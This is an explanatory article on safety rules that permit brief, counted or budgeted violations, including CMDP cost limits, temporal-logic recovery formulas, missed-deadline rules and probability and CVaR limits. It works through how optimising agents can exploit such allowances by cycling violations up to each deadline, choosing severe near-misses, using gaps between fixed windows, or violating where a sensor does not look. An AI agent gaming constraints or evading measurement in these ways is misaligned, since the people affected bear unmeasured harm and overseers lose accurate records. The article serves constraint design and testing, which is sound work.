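# Safety constraints that allow brief or budgeted violations, and how agents exploit the allowance

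## What does it mean for a safety rule to allow brief violations?

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet while it pursues some other goal. A warehouse vehicle must keep its distance from people, a heating controller must hold a room within a comfortable range, and an online service must answer requests in time. Some constraints are absolute, but many tolerate a breach that ends quickly, happens rarely or stays within a budget. Control engineers, machine learning researchers and the operators of online services all write such rules, then give them to software that searches for the highest score it can reach. If the tolerated breaches raise the score, they may well become routine.

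Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score well. An agent is any system that chooses actions to score well on an objective, whether engineers trained it or programmed it by hand. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Reward is the number the agent tries to maximize, such as parcels delivered. A violation is a moment or episode in which the safety condition is false. Cost is a separate number that measures violation and adds up over time. The allowance is the amount of violation a rule permits, and the limit is the number at which the allowance ends.

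### Forbidding violations and budgeting them

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) writes a strict distance rule as distance$(s_t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time step $t$, and the inequality has to hold at every step. A single step below $d_{\text{safe}}$ breaks the rule, however well the rest of the run goes. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put hard constraints like this at the top of three levels of safety, followed by constraints that hold with a stated probability, and then soft constraints, which only discourage violation with a penalty or keep its expected total under a threshold. Liu, Halev and Liu, in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish instantaneous constraints, which apply to each step, from cumulative constraints, which apply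 to the sum or mean of many steps.

The standard model for a cumulative rule is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In words, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays at or below the limit. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

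Here $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost, $T$ the last step of the episode and $d$ the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common forms of constraint and count this one among the most popular. Their version also multiplies later terms by a discount factor below 1, so a violation far in the future counts less than one now.

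The formula adds up cost over an episode, so the timing of the cost doesn't matter. It also averages over runs, so no single run can break the constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) notes that the constraint requires averaging over many trajectories. With a limit of 25 per episode, a policy complies if it incurs a cost of 25 every time, or if it incurs none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Pooling means judging violations by a total or average, so that safe cases offset unsafe ones.

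A CMDP can still express a strict rule by setting the cost limit to zero. If cost is never negative, its average can be zero only when violations have probability zero. Other rules translate less exactly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected total cost, although with a suitable choice of cost, meeting the cost limit guarantees meeting the probability limit.

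### Why designers grant allowances

Some strict rules are impossible to keep. If a person walks towards a vehicle faster than it can back away, no policy can maintain a minimum distance between them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the same argument about self-driving cars. A neighbouring vehicle may crowd the car out of its lane, and an "always in lane" requirement does not allow even occasional, brief departures. They prefer to ask how soon the car returns to its lane and how long it then stays there.

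Control theory has a more general version of this problem. In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) consider disturbances that have no maximum size. These will eventually push a system out of any bounded region with probability one, so some relaxation of the constraints is "simply unavoidable". The title refers to their analogy of a driver with a flat tyre, who isn't helped by having calculated before the journey that a puncture was unlikely.

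A rule that allows no violations can also leave a machine without instructions. Many industrial systems use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the near future and applies the first step of the solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that hard constraints can make this problem unsolvable, so the controller has no command to send. That paper replaces the hard limit with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, which guarantees that a solution exists. Fiacchini and colleagues instead enlarge the permitted region when the measured state requires it, and penalise the enlargement.

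Another reason to allow brief violations is that guarding against all of them can make a controller perform worse. A robust controller plans against the worst disturbance in a known range at every step. *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) describes the result as excessive conservatism, which reduces performance and narrows the range of conditions in which the controller can work at all. Its example of a rule that avoids this is a European building standard that permits conditions outside the comfort range for 5% of the time on average.

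Another reason to allow brief violations is that a sensor may report one that never happened. Kidman (2019), a safety engineer at the scanner manufacturer SICK, explains in *6 common mistakes when setting up safety laser scanners* that a scanner typically has to detect an object in two successive scans before it stops the machine. Installers can raise that number so that insects and weld sparks cause fewer shutdowns, but the scanner then reacts more slowly to people. The protective field may have to be enlarged to compensate, and if the setting is too high, a person may pass through a vertical field undetected. For fixed machinery, SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) uses an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second, so each extra 60 milliseconds of response time adds almost 10 centimetres to the required safety distance.

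Hospitals face the same trade-off. *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* (Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues, 2017) re-examined monitoring data from surgical operations. Of 4,893 conventional alarms, reviewers judged 3,515 clinically irrelevant. Threshold violations that were mild, brief or both had caused 81% of the irrelevant alarms. The researchers then delayed each alarm by a time that depended on how far the reading was past the threshold. Irrelevant alarms fell to 931, but the new algorithm missed 13 of 645 relevant events, and the researchers called for a prospective study to test its safety. A fixed delay may also reduce unhelpful alarms. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) reports a calculation that 67% of ineffective and ignored alarms in one intensive care unit would disappear if a change had to persist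 for 19 seconds before triggering an alarm. However, a delay alone cannot distinguish a false reading from a real violation that is brief.

Not every safety rule should allow brief violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard rules where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision between cars, and soft ones where the system can recover, such as driving slightly too fast. Operators of electricity networks may permit limits to be exceeded temporarily, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), but most limits must hold at every instant. A rule about distance from people is difficult to classify as hard or soft, because violations range from coming slightly too close to nearly colliding.

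### One log, four rules

Designers can measure an allowance in several ways. A duration rule sets a deadline for recovery, which engineers often write in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for specifying how a measured quantity must behave over time. A count rule permits a limited number of violations. Liu and colleagues mention a shared phone plan on which each member may exceed their portion a limited number of times. A probability rule, or chance constraint, caps how likely a violation is. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) caps accumulated cost. A severity rule weighs how bad the violations are, for instance through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of all outcomes.

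The unit used to measure violations can reverse a verdict. Suppose a warehouse vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from people, and a log records its distance from the nearest person once a second for 100 seconds. The distance is 0.9 metres in seconds 31 to 34, 0.2 metres in second 80, and at least 1 metre in every other second.

| Rule | Relevant figure in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never closer than 1 m | 5 seconds too close | Fails |
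| At most 5 seconds too close in total | 5 seconds | Passes, with nothing to spare |
| Recover within 3 seconds | Longest run: 4 seconds | Fails |
| Too close at most 5% of the time | 5 seconds in 100 | Passes, with nothing to spare |

The recovery rule fails the vehicle for the less dangerous episode. The four seconds at 0.9 metres exceed the rule's three-second limit, while the single second at 0.2 metres, when the vehicle almost hit somebody, falls within it. The other two tolerant rules also allow the near miss, counting it as one second of violation like any other. Changing the 0.2 to 0.9, or to 0.01, would not alter any verdict in the table.

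The percentage rule is also ambiguous about when the limit must hold. Shi and Jones distinguish a bound on the long-run average from a bound that must hold at every moment so far. The log passes at second 100, but under the second kind of bound it had already failed by second 32, when the vehicle had been too close for 2 of the 32 seconds, or just over 6%.

A different cost function would account for severity. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, let the designer choose a loss function for violations, so a rule can count violations or weight them by severity. If the vehicle's cost is the shortfall in metres, the four mild seconds add up to 0.4 and the near miss to 0.8. Squaring each second's shortfall widens the gap, giving 0.04 and 0.64. But violations are still pooled. Without squaring, eight seconds at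 0.9 metres add up to the same total as one second at 0.2, so any limit on the sum that permits one also permits the other.

### Three ways to exploit an allowance

"Exploiting the allowance" can refer to three kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An agent may use the allowance because violations increase its reward. The vehicle drives close to people for five seconds in every hundred because the shorter route lets it deliver more parcels. A sign of this is that violations and reward both rise when the designer loosens the limit. The limit is then binding, meaning that it keeps the agent from earning more reward.

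An agent may also use its permitted violations in ways that cause harm the rule doesn't measure. The vehicle could spend its five seconds at 0.2 metres rather than 0.9 if that saved more time. Under the recovery rule, it could stay too close for three seconds, retreat for one and come back, repeating this indefinitely. An investigator can't detect this from the totals, and has to look at how severe the violations are and when they occur, then compare that with the behaviour of a similar agent under a different rule.

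The agent may also change what gets counted. If the scanner covers only the front of the vehicle, an agent that passes too close to people on an uncovered side will log no violations. The log is then wrong, and only a second, independent measurement of distance would reveal the error.

None of these requires the agent to intend to cheat, because a training process that rewards deliveries and checks the log will favour whatever policy scores well on both.

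The reason an agent's violation rate stays near the limit also matters. Shi and Jones designed their controller to keep it there. The controller keeps a running number that rises slightly after every safe step and falls after every violation, and it plans for larger disturbances as the number falls. With a 5% target, one violation cancels the gain from nineteen safe steps, and the feedback keeps the average around 5%. If this controller's violation rate hovers just under the limit, it is working as designed. The same pattern in an agent that learned only from reward and a cost limit would suggest that the agent had found a use for violations that nobody had programmed.

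Whether using an allowance is a fault usually depends on why it was granted. A building that drifts outside the comfort range for 5% of the hours is doing what the standard permits, and a heating system that never let this happen might be wasting energy. An allowance for disturbances is more like a reserve. If a vehicle with a five-second allowance uses it all on shortcuts, it has none left when somebody steps out from behind a shelf, and the sixth second breaks the rule. A tolerance for sensor noise was never meant to cover real violations, so an agent that learns to pass people within the scanner's delay is exploiting a gap, even if it stays within every limit the designer set.

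## How does temporal logic state that a violation must end in time?

The three-second recovery rule lets the warehouse vehicle go back towards people repeatedly, because it sets a deadline for recovery but no minimum duration for it. Signal temporal logic (STL) helps expose gaps like this because the writer must put a number on each time bound, and anyone can then calculate how much violation the formula permits.

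### Reading a formula

An STL formula describes a signal, meaning a quantity that changes over time, such as the distance $d$ between the vehicle and the nearest person. The simplest formula is a predicate, an inequality that is true or false at each moment, such as $d \ge 1$. The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\to$ means "if ... then". Time runs in steps, one per measurement, and three operators refer to it:

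- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ is true at every step from $a$ to $b$ steps from now.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ is true at one or more of those steps.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("until") means that $\varphi_2$ is true at some step between $a$ and $b$ steps from now, and that $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before it.

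The strict distance rule is $\mathbf{G}(d \ge 1)$, where $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") is written without time bounds because it covers the whole log. The recovery rule is $\mathbf{G}\big(\neg(d \ge 1) \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(d \ge 1)\big)$. Whenever the vehicle is too close, it must be at a safe distance at some point in the next 3 seconds.

STL also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For the predicate $d \ge 1$ the value is $d - 1$, so a distance of 0.9 metres gives −0.1. "Not" flips the sign, "always" takes the lowest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. A positive value means the formula is true, and a negative value means it is false.

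The vehicle's log has four seconds at 0.9 metres and one at 0.2. The strict rule has a robustness of −0.8 on this log, which comes entirely from the near miss at 0.2 metres and would be the same if the vehicle had spent forty seconds at 0.9 metres instead of four. The recovery rule has a robustness of −0.1, which comes entirely from the milder four-second episode, because the near miss ended in time.

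### Recovering and staying recovered

Chen and colleagues, who used the self-driving car crowded out of its lane to argue for tolerant rules, wrote a formula that sets both a deadline for recovery and a minimum duration for it:

$$(\neg\varphi)\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\ \big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the safety condition, and $R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ is short for the whole formula. The formula requires $\varphi$ to become true within $\alpha$ steps and then stay true for $\beta$ steps. (The round bracket excludes the endpoint, so the count is exactly $\beta$.) Chen and colleagues call the first property recoverability, the second durability, and the combination resilience.

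Simpler templates are either too strict or too weak. "Always safe", $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, forbids even a brief violation. "Eventually safe", $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, requires only one safe step. "Always recovers", $\mathbf{G}(\neg\varphi \to \mathbf{F}\varphi)$ with time bounds, requires the system to return to safety after every violation but allows another violation immediately afterward.

The closest alternative to the resilience formula is "eventually stable", $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\alpha]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\varphi$, which requires a run of $\beta$ safe steps to begin within $\alpha$ steps. Any recovery in that window can satisfy it, whereas the resilience formula considers only the first. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 8, and that a vehicle is too close during steps 0 to 3, safe at step 4, too close again during steps 5 to 9, and safe from step 10 onwards. This behavior satisfies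 the stability formula because a lasting recovery begins at step 10, but it violates the resilience formula because the first recovery, at step 4, lasted only one step. Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how fast a system recovers and how long the recovery lasts, and the stability formula leaves it unclear which recovery to measure.

Their measurement is a pair of numbers:

$$(\alpha - t_{\text{rec}},\ \ t_{\text{dur}} - \beta)$$

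where $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the time taken to recover and $t_{\text{dur}}$ is the time for which the recovery lasts. Take $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 10$ for the warehouse log. From second 31 the vehicle needs 4 seconds to recover and then keeps its distance for 45, which gives (−1, 35), a failure by one second. From second 80 it recovers after 1 second and keeps its distance for the 20 seconds that remain, which gives (2, 10). The near miss passes on both counts, since neither number measures how close the vehicle came.

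Chen and colleagues rank pairs first by how many of the two requirements they meet, so (1, 1) beats (−2, 3), where recovery comes two steps too late. They leave (2, 5) and (3, 3) unranked because recovery lasts longer in (2, 5) but comes sooner in (3, 3). An agent that recovers at the last allowed step and then stays safe for exactly $\beta$ steps scores (0, 0) and still satisfies the formula. If a log showed (0, 0) at the start of one violation after another, that would be reason to suspect that the agent is timing its violations.

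A controller can also use the pair as its objective. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built one called ResilienC, which plans a short way ahead and tries to maximise both numbers. The two often conflict. A car that steers aggressively back into its lane recovers quickly but may overshoot and leave again, whereas a cautious car takes longer to return and then stays. ResilienC finds the best compromises and picks one using a preference chosen by the designer. Its objective has no separate reward that violations could increase, so using up the allowance doesn't improve the controller's score. But it optimises only the first recovery within its planning horizon, so what happens after that recovery ends doesn't affect the score.

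### How much violation an agent can get

Suppose violations increase an agent's reward and the agent can start and stop them at will. Under the "always recovers" template, it can violate the constraint for $\alpha$ steps, comply for one step, and repeat. It spends $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ of its time in violation, which is two thirds when $\alpha$ is 2.

If the resilience formula applies at the start of every violation, at least $\beta$ safe steps must follow each stretch of up to $\alpha$ violating ones. The largest possible share of violating steps is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 20% when $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 8.

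The phrase "at the start of every violation" matters because $R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ on its own covers only one violation. To cover a whole interval $I$, Chen and colleagues put "always" in front, giving $\mathbf{G}_I R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$, and describe the result as enforcing resilience for each recovery in the interval. Read literally, the formula is much stricter. At a step where the vehicle is already safe, the "until" allows no delay, so $R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ requires $\beta$ safe steps starting immediately. If $\beta$ is at least 2, this fails at the last safe step before a new violation, because the vehicle is too close at the next step. $\mathbf{G}_I R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ can therefore permit only a violation that is already under way when the interval begins.

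A worked example by Chen and colleagues contains such a case. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, one of the worst scores they list for a signal is (1, −1), at step 5. The signal satisfies the condition at that step, so it has nothing to recover from, but its durability score is negative because the next violation is one step away. The end of a recording can have the same effect. In their simulation, a delivery drone never exceeded its height limit of 120 metres, yet its score was (4, −4) because no flight time remained at the final instant to show durability.

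A designer who wants to permit repeated brief violations can instead write $\mathbf{G}_I\big(\neg\varphi \to R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)\big)$, which applies the resilience formula only at steps where the condition is false. Checking only the first step of each violation gives the same result, because later steps are closer to the same recovery.

| Rule, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=8$ | Formula | Largest long-run share of time in violation |
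|---|---|---|
| Always safe | $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ | 0% |
| Always recovers | $\mathbf{G}(\neg\varphi \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,\alpha]}\varphi)$ | 67% |
| Stable after each violation | $\mathbf{G}(\neg\varphi \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,\alpha]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\varphi)$ | 20% |
| Resilient after each violation | $\mathbf{G}(\neg\varphi \to R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi))$ | 20% |
| Resilient at every step | $\mathbf{G}R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ | 0%, apart from a violation at the very start |

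The "always recovers" rule also becomes weaker as sensors get faster. If one step is one second, a 2-second deadline lets the agent violate the constraint two thirds of the time. With ten measurements a second, the same deadline is 20 steps but the required return is still one step, so the agent can violate the constraint in 20 steps out of 21, or 95% of the time. The resilience formula doesn't have this problem, because $\beta$ grows along with $\alpha$ when the designer converts seconds into steps.

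A designer can also choose an acceptable share of time in violation and work backwards. With $\alpha = 2$, keeping the share to 5% requires $\beta = 38$. A bound on the average time in violation would set the share directly, but would not limit how long each violation lasts. These shares are upper limits, because a real vehicle needs time to move towards people and away again, which would reduce the time it could spend too close.

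Small changes in how a formula is written can also change the verdict a lot. The delivery drone was supposed to stay at least 1.5 metres from buildings but repeatedly came closer while climbing in an unstable spiral with its load. Chen and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 4 seconds. With "always" outside the resilience formula, the worst recovery took 4.25 seconds, which was 0.25 seconds too long. Moving "always" inside changed the condition to recover to "no violations for the next 130 seconds", which was first true 77.3 seconds into the flight, 73.3 seconds too late.

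### Scores that let one violation hide others

The robustness described so far is measured in distance, or whatever else the signal measures. Time robustness measures how far a signal could shift in time before the verdict changed. For a single predicate, it is the number of steps the current truth value will last, positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. "Always" again takes the minimum and "eventually" the maximum.

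*Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) gives an example in which time robustness doesn't distinguish a smaller violation from a larger one. A signal has to stay above a threshold from step 15 to step 60. One signal misses nine steps at one end of that window, and another misses the same nine steps plus nine more at the other end. Both receive the same time robustness because the violation they share sets the minimum. The scores remain equal when a later task is added, even though one signal completes it and the other misses the deadline by four steps, because the earlier violation still determines both scores. An agent trained on this score would gain nothing from completing the later task on time once the earlier violation had happened.

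The score is also uninformative at the deadline. If a task is due between steps 5 and 10, finishing at step 10 and finishing at step 11 both give a time robustness of zero. This matters because an agent that uses its whole allowance finishes at exactly the last permitted step.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray propose measuring temporal relaxation, which is how much the time windows would have to change for the signal to comply. The measure is meant for cases where a robot can't meet all its deadlines and loosening the threshold wouldn't help, for instance because the robot has to handle an object in a fixed place. "Eventually" windows may grow and "always" windows may shrink, up to a tolerance the designer sets. On this measure, the two signals score 9/46 and 18/46, where 46 is the number of steps in the window and lower is better. With the later task included, they score 9/92 and 11/46.

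The new measure also has weaknesses. It averages over tasks, which is pooling again, so a success can offset a failure. Completing the later task halved the first signal's score from 9/46 to 9/92, although its violation was as long as before. The averaging can also make it worthwhile to abandon a demanding task if that helps the others. Buyukkocak and Aksaray present this as useful when a mission is infeasible.

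Agents can also exploit how the method shrinks an "always" window by trimming it from its ends. If the signal drops below the threshold at step 30, the trimmed window has to start at step 31. Steps 15 to 29 then no longer count, so the agent can violate the constraint throughout them without further penalty.

Relaxation can also move time between tasks. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that must take a customer somewhere within 20 minutes and then collect food within the next 60. The relaxed rules allow one task to run late if the other is short enough to keep the whole mission within its original 80 minutes. The vehicle could deliver the customer after 40 minutes, provided that it collected the food within the next 40.

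Time robustness is more useful as a required margin. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) train an agent to maximise the probability that it would still satisfy the formula after any delay of up to $\delta$ steps. Finishing at the last permitted moment counts as failure, because one step of delay would break the rule. They report that the trained policies tolerate more delay. The margin encourages the agent to finish earlier, but doesn't by itself require a recovery to last.

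### Missed deadlines and moving windows

Engineers who schedule computing tasks have a simpler way to limit repeated violations. Bernat, Burns and Liamosi (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, observed that most systems with supposedly strict deadlines could miss some of them if the misses followed a known and predictable pattern. A braking controller, for example, might tolerate one late calculation but not five in a row. The usual weakly hard rule permits at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $k$ consecutive runs of a task. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking the safety of such systems, contrasts this with soft deadlines, under which any run may be late. Engineers can still make firm guarantees under a weakly hard rule, because they can examine the worst pattern it permits.

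A limit on missed deadlines in any 10 consecutive runs is stricter than the same limit on each separate block of 10. Suppose a task may miss 2 deadlines in every 10 runs, and a monitor restarts its count after each tenth run. If the task misses its deadlines in runs 9 through 12, each block contains two misses, so the monitor reports no violation. A monitor with a sliding window checks every set of 10 consecutive runs. It reports a violation because runs 3 to 12 contain all four misses.

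Fixed windows permit up to $2m$ misses in a row, although both versions limit misses to 20% of deadlines in the long run. If a warehouse vehicle may be too close to somebody for 5 seconds in each 100-second block, it can stay too close for 10 seconds in a row by using the last 5 seconds of one block and the first 5 of the next.

A sliding window still lets an agent use all $m$ misses consecutively. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes how to prevent this by combining limits, such as at most 2 misses in 10 runs and at most 1 in any 2, so that the task never misses twice in a row. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) lists related rules, including a cap on consecutive misses and a minimum number of consecutive successes.

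The resilience formula is related to these rules but stricter. If every violation lasts at most $\alpha$ steps and at least $\beta$ safe steps follow it, then no window of $\alpha+\beta$ steps can contain more than $\alpha$ violating ones. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$, that is at most 2 in any 10. A task that misses one run, completes three and misses another may satisfy this 2-in-10 rule, but it breaks the formula because its recovery lasted only three runs instead of eight.

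Some schedulers use the permitted deadline misses on purpose. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) notes that the rule doesn't fix how the misses are spaced, so the scheduler has to choose. Its scheduler plans a repeating sequence of successes and misses, and gives high priority only to the runs that have to finish on time. Spreading 2 misses evenly over 10 runs, for example, means one miss after every four successes. *REPOSE* (2026) describes a scheduler that lets control tasks miss a limited number of deadlines so that the processor can do security work. The scheduler keeps a record of each task's successes and misses, and checks it before allowing another miss.

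*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler for neural network computations that learns to do something similar. Part of its reward is a penalty proportional to the gap, in either direction, between the share of a client's deadlines it meets and a target share. If the target is 95%, meeting 99% of deadlines incurs the same penalty as meeting 91%. The reward also favours finishing early and penalises missing a strict deadline far more heavily, which encourages punctuality. Still, the scheduler may well end up near the target, because its designers chose that target and penalised departures from it.

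### Have researchers tested learning agents for cycling?

Recent methods for learning from STL report whether agents satisfy a formula, but none of those discussed here tests whether an agent repeats permitted violations for gain. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use a rule close to the kind such a test would need. They trained agents in five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving robotic arms. The agent had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, stay inside outer limits, and return to the centre within 30 steps of being in either region. This return requirement is of the "always recovers" type and sets no minimum stay in the centre. Ignoring travel time, an agent that preferred the outer regions could spend 30 of every 31 steps there.

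But the agents had no reason to prefer them, because Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' rewards so that the agents learned from the formula alone. They then measured how often and how robustly the agents satisfied the formula. Their method reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates on the full task. These results show that agents can learn a rule with a recovery deadline, but not whether they would exploit one.

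Their training signal may even discourage cycling. It comes from an automaton, a state machine that tracks which parts of the formula are still outstanding. In a worked example with a rule to return within one time unit, the reward starts at 0.1 per step. It drops to 0.08 and then 0.07 while the agent is near the boundary and return timers are running, and rises to 0.09 when the agent is well inside again. The agent therefore gets less reward while a return is outstanding, even if it then returns on schedule. A separate reward for being outside could outweigh this reduction, but testing that would require an experiment that includes such a reward.

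Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, convert a formula into a moving region, or tube, and reward the agent for staying near its centre. In their cart-pole experiment, the cart slipped slightly outside the tube between seconds 10 and 12, then returned. They count this as an advantage over controllers that fail completely when the system leaves the tube, but acknowledge that a brief excursion could cause a collision where safety is critical. Leaving the tube reduced the agent's reward, so the excursion was probably a tracking error rather than an exploit. The tasks also had fixed times, such as reaching one place between seconds 10 and 12 and another between seconds 18 and 20, so the agent had no recurring recovery deadline to exploit.

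Lin and colleagues gave their agent a competing reward. Their simulated robot had to collect and deliver a package in each 62-step episode with at least a required probability, and it earned points for visiting certain cells of a grid. At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses between a policy meant to satisfy the delivery rule and one meant only to earn points. If the first policy succeeds at least 95% of the time and the designer requires 80%, the algorithm uses it in about 84% of episodes, since $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$, and disregards the rule in the rest.

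The robot's success rate therefore followed the required probability. An earlier method, from *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021), satisfied the rule more often than necessary and collected fewer points. With both methods, the robot collected fewer points as the required probability rose, which suggests that the requirement was limiting its score. But Lin and colleagues had programmed the algorithm to use the allowance, so the robot didn't discover how to do this itself.

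Both methods also check the rule on consecutive, non-overlapping episodes, which act as fixed windows. A robot that must visit a charging station once per 62-step episode can go at the start of one episode and the end of the next, leaving more than 120 steps between visits.

Existing theory is enough to test for cycling. A researcher could reward an agent for each step in violation, train it once under "always recovers" and once under the resilience formula, and compare the fraction of time it spends in violation with the respective limits of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. These limits would stay the same if the researcher added a shield, a program that overrides any action that would break the formula, because the shield enforces only what the formula requires.

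## What do a probability limit and a tail-average limit leave unlimited?

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not the harm it does. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, still permits a loss of any size if the loss is rare enough. Both seem better suited to preventing disasters than a recovery deadline, which limits only how long a violation lasts. Much of the theory of how optimisers respond to these limits comes from finance, because banks use both to restrain their traders.

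### Six versions of a 5% rule

A rule that lets a warehouse vehicle come too close to people "5% of the time" can mean at least six things. Shi and Jones, whose controller tracks a time-averaged target, distinguish five of them. Jiang and colleagues use a sixth, which limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold.

In the table, $v_t$ is 1 if the vehicle is too close at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $x_t$ is the state at that step, and $p$ is 5%. The whole-run rule has a cost threshold of zero, so any violation counts. Vehicle A keeps its distance throughout 95% of its runs and is too close throughout the other 5%. Vehicle B is too close at every twentieth step of every run.

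| Version | Condition | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | $\Pr(v_t=1)\le p$ at every step | Passes | Fails |
| Conditional | $\Pr(v_{t+1}=1 \mid x_t)\le p$ in every state | Fails | Fails |
| Whole run | $\Pr(\text{any violation in the run})\le p$ | Passes | Fails |
| Average probability | Mean of $\Pr(v_i=1)$ over steps 1 to $t$ is at most $p$, for every $t$ | Passes | Passes |
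| Time average, long run | Share of violating steps settles at or below $p$ | Fails | Passes |
| Time average, every step | Share of violating steps so far never exceeds $p$ | Fails | Passes |

The conditional version is stricter than the per-step one because it has to hold in every situation, including just after a violation. Vehicle A fails it because once it gets too close, it is certain to stay too close. Shi and Jones note that controllers often enforce the conditional version to guarantee the per-step one, which can make them more conservative than necessary. The average-probability version is weaker than both, since safe steps can make up for a risky one later.

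A whole-run limit of 5% is also stricter than a per-step limit of 5%. A vehicle with an independent 5% chance of a violation at each step meets the per-step and conditional limits, but about 99.4% of its 100-step runs contain a violation. To limit violations to at most 5% of 100-step runs, a designer could set the per-step limit at 0.05%, because the probabilities over 100 steps then add up to at most 5%.

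Time averages apply to each run separately, so Vehicle A's many safe runs can't offset its bad ones. A per-step limit guarantees the long-run average only if, roughly, all long runs have the same statistics. Shi and Jones describe this extra condition as mild, but Vehicle A doesn't meet it. The every-step average is the stricter of the two time averages. With a 5% limit, it forbids any violation in the first 19 steps, because even one in 19 is more than 5%.

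All six versions record a violation as a yes or a no. Suppose a rule permits harm greater than 1 in at most 5% of runs. One agent causes harm of size 2 in exactly 5% of its runs, and another causes harm of size 1,000 equally often. Both pass, although the average harm per run is 0.1 for the first and 50 for the second. If the larger harm brings even slightly more reward, the best policy under the rule causes it.

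### From a probability to an average loss

Value at risk (VaR) expresses a chance constraint as an amount. It is the loss that an agent exceeds with no more than a given probability, such as 5%, over a given period. Capping the 5% VaR at 1 is therefore the same as capping the probability of a loss above 1 at 5%.

CVaR, also called expected shortfall, averages the losses beyond that point. For the two agents above, the average over the worst 5% of runs is 2 for the first and 1,000 for the second, assuming the other 95% cause no harm. A CVaR limit of 10 therefore allows the first agent but not the second. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same percentage, so a cap on CVaR also caps VaR.

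Calculating CVaR seems to require finding the worst outcomes first and then averaging them. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to do both at once:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(L)=\min_{a}\Big\{a+\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-a)^{+}\big]\Big\}$$

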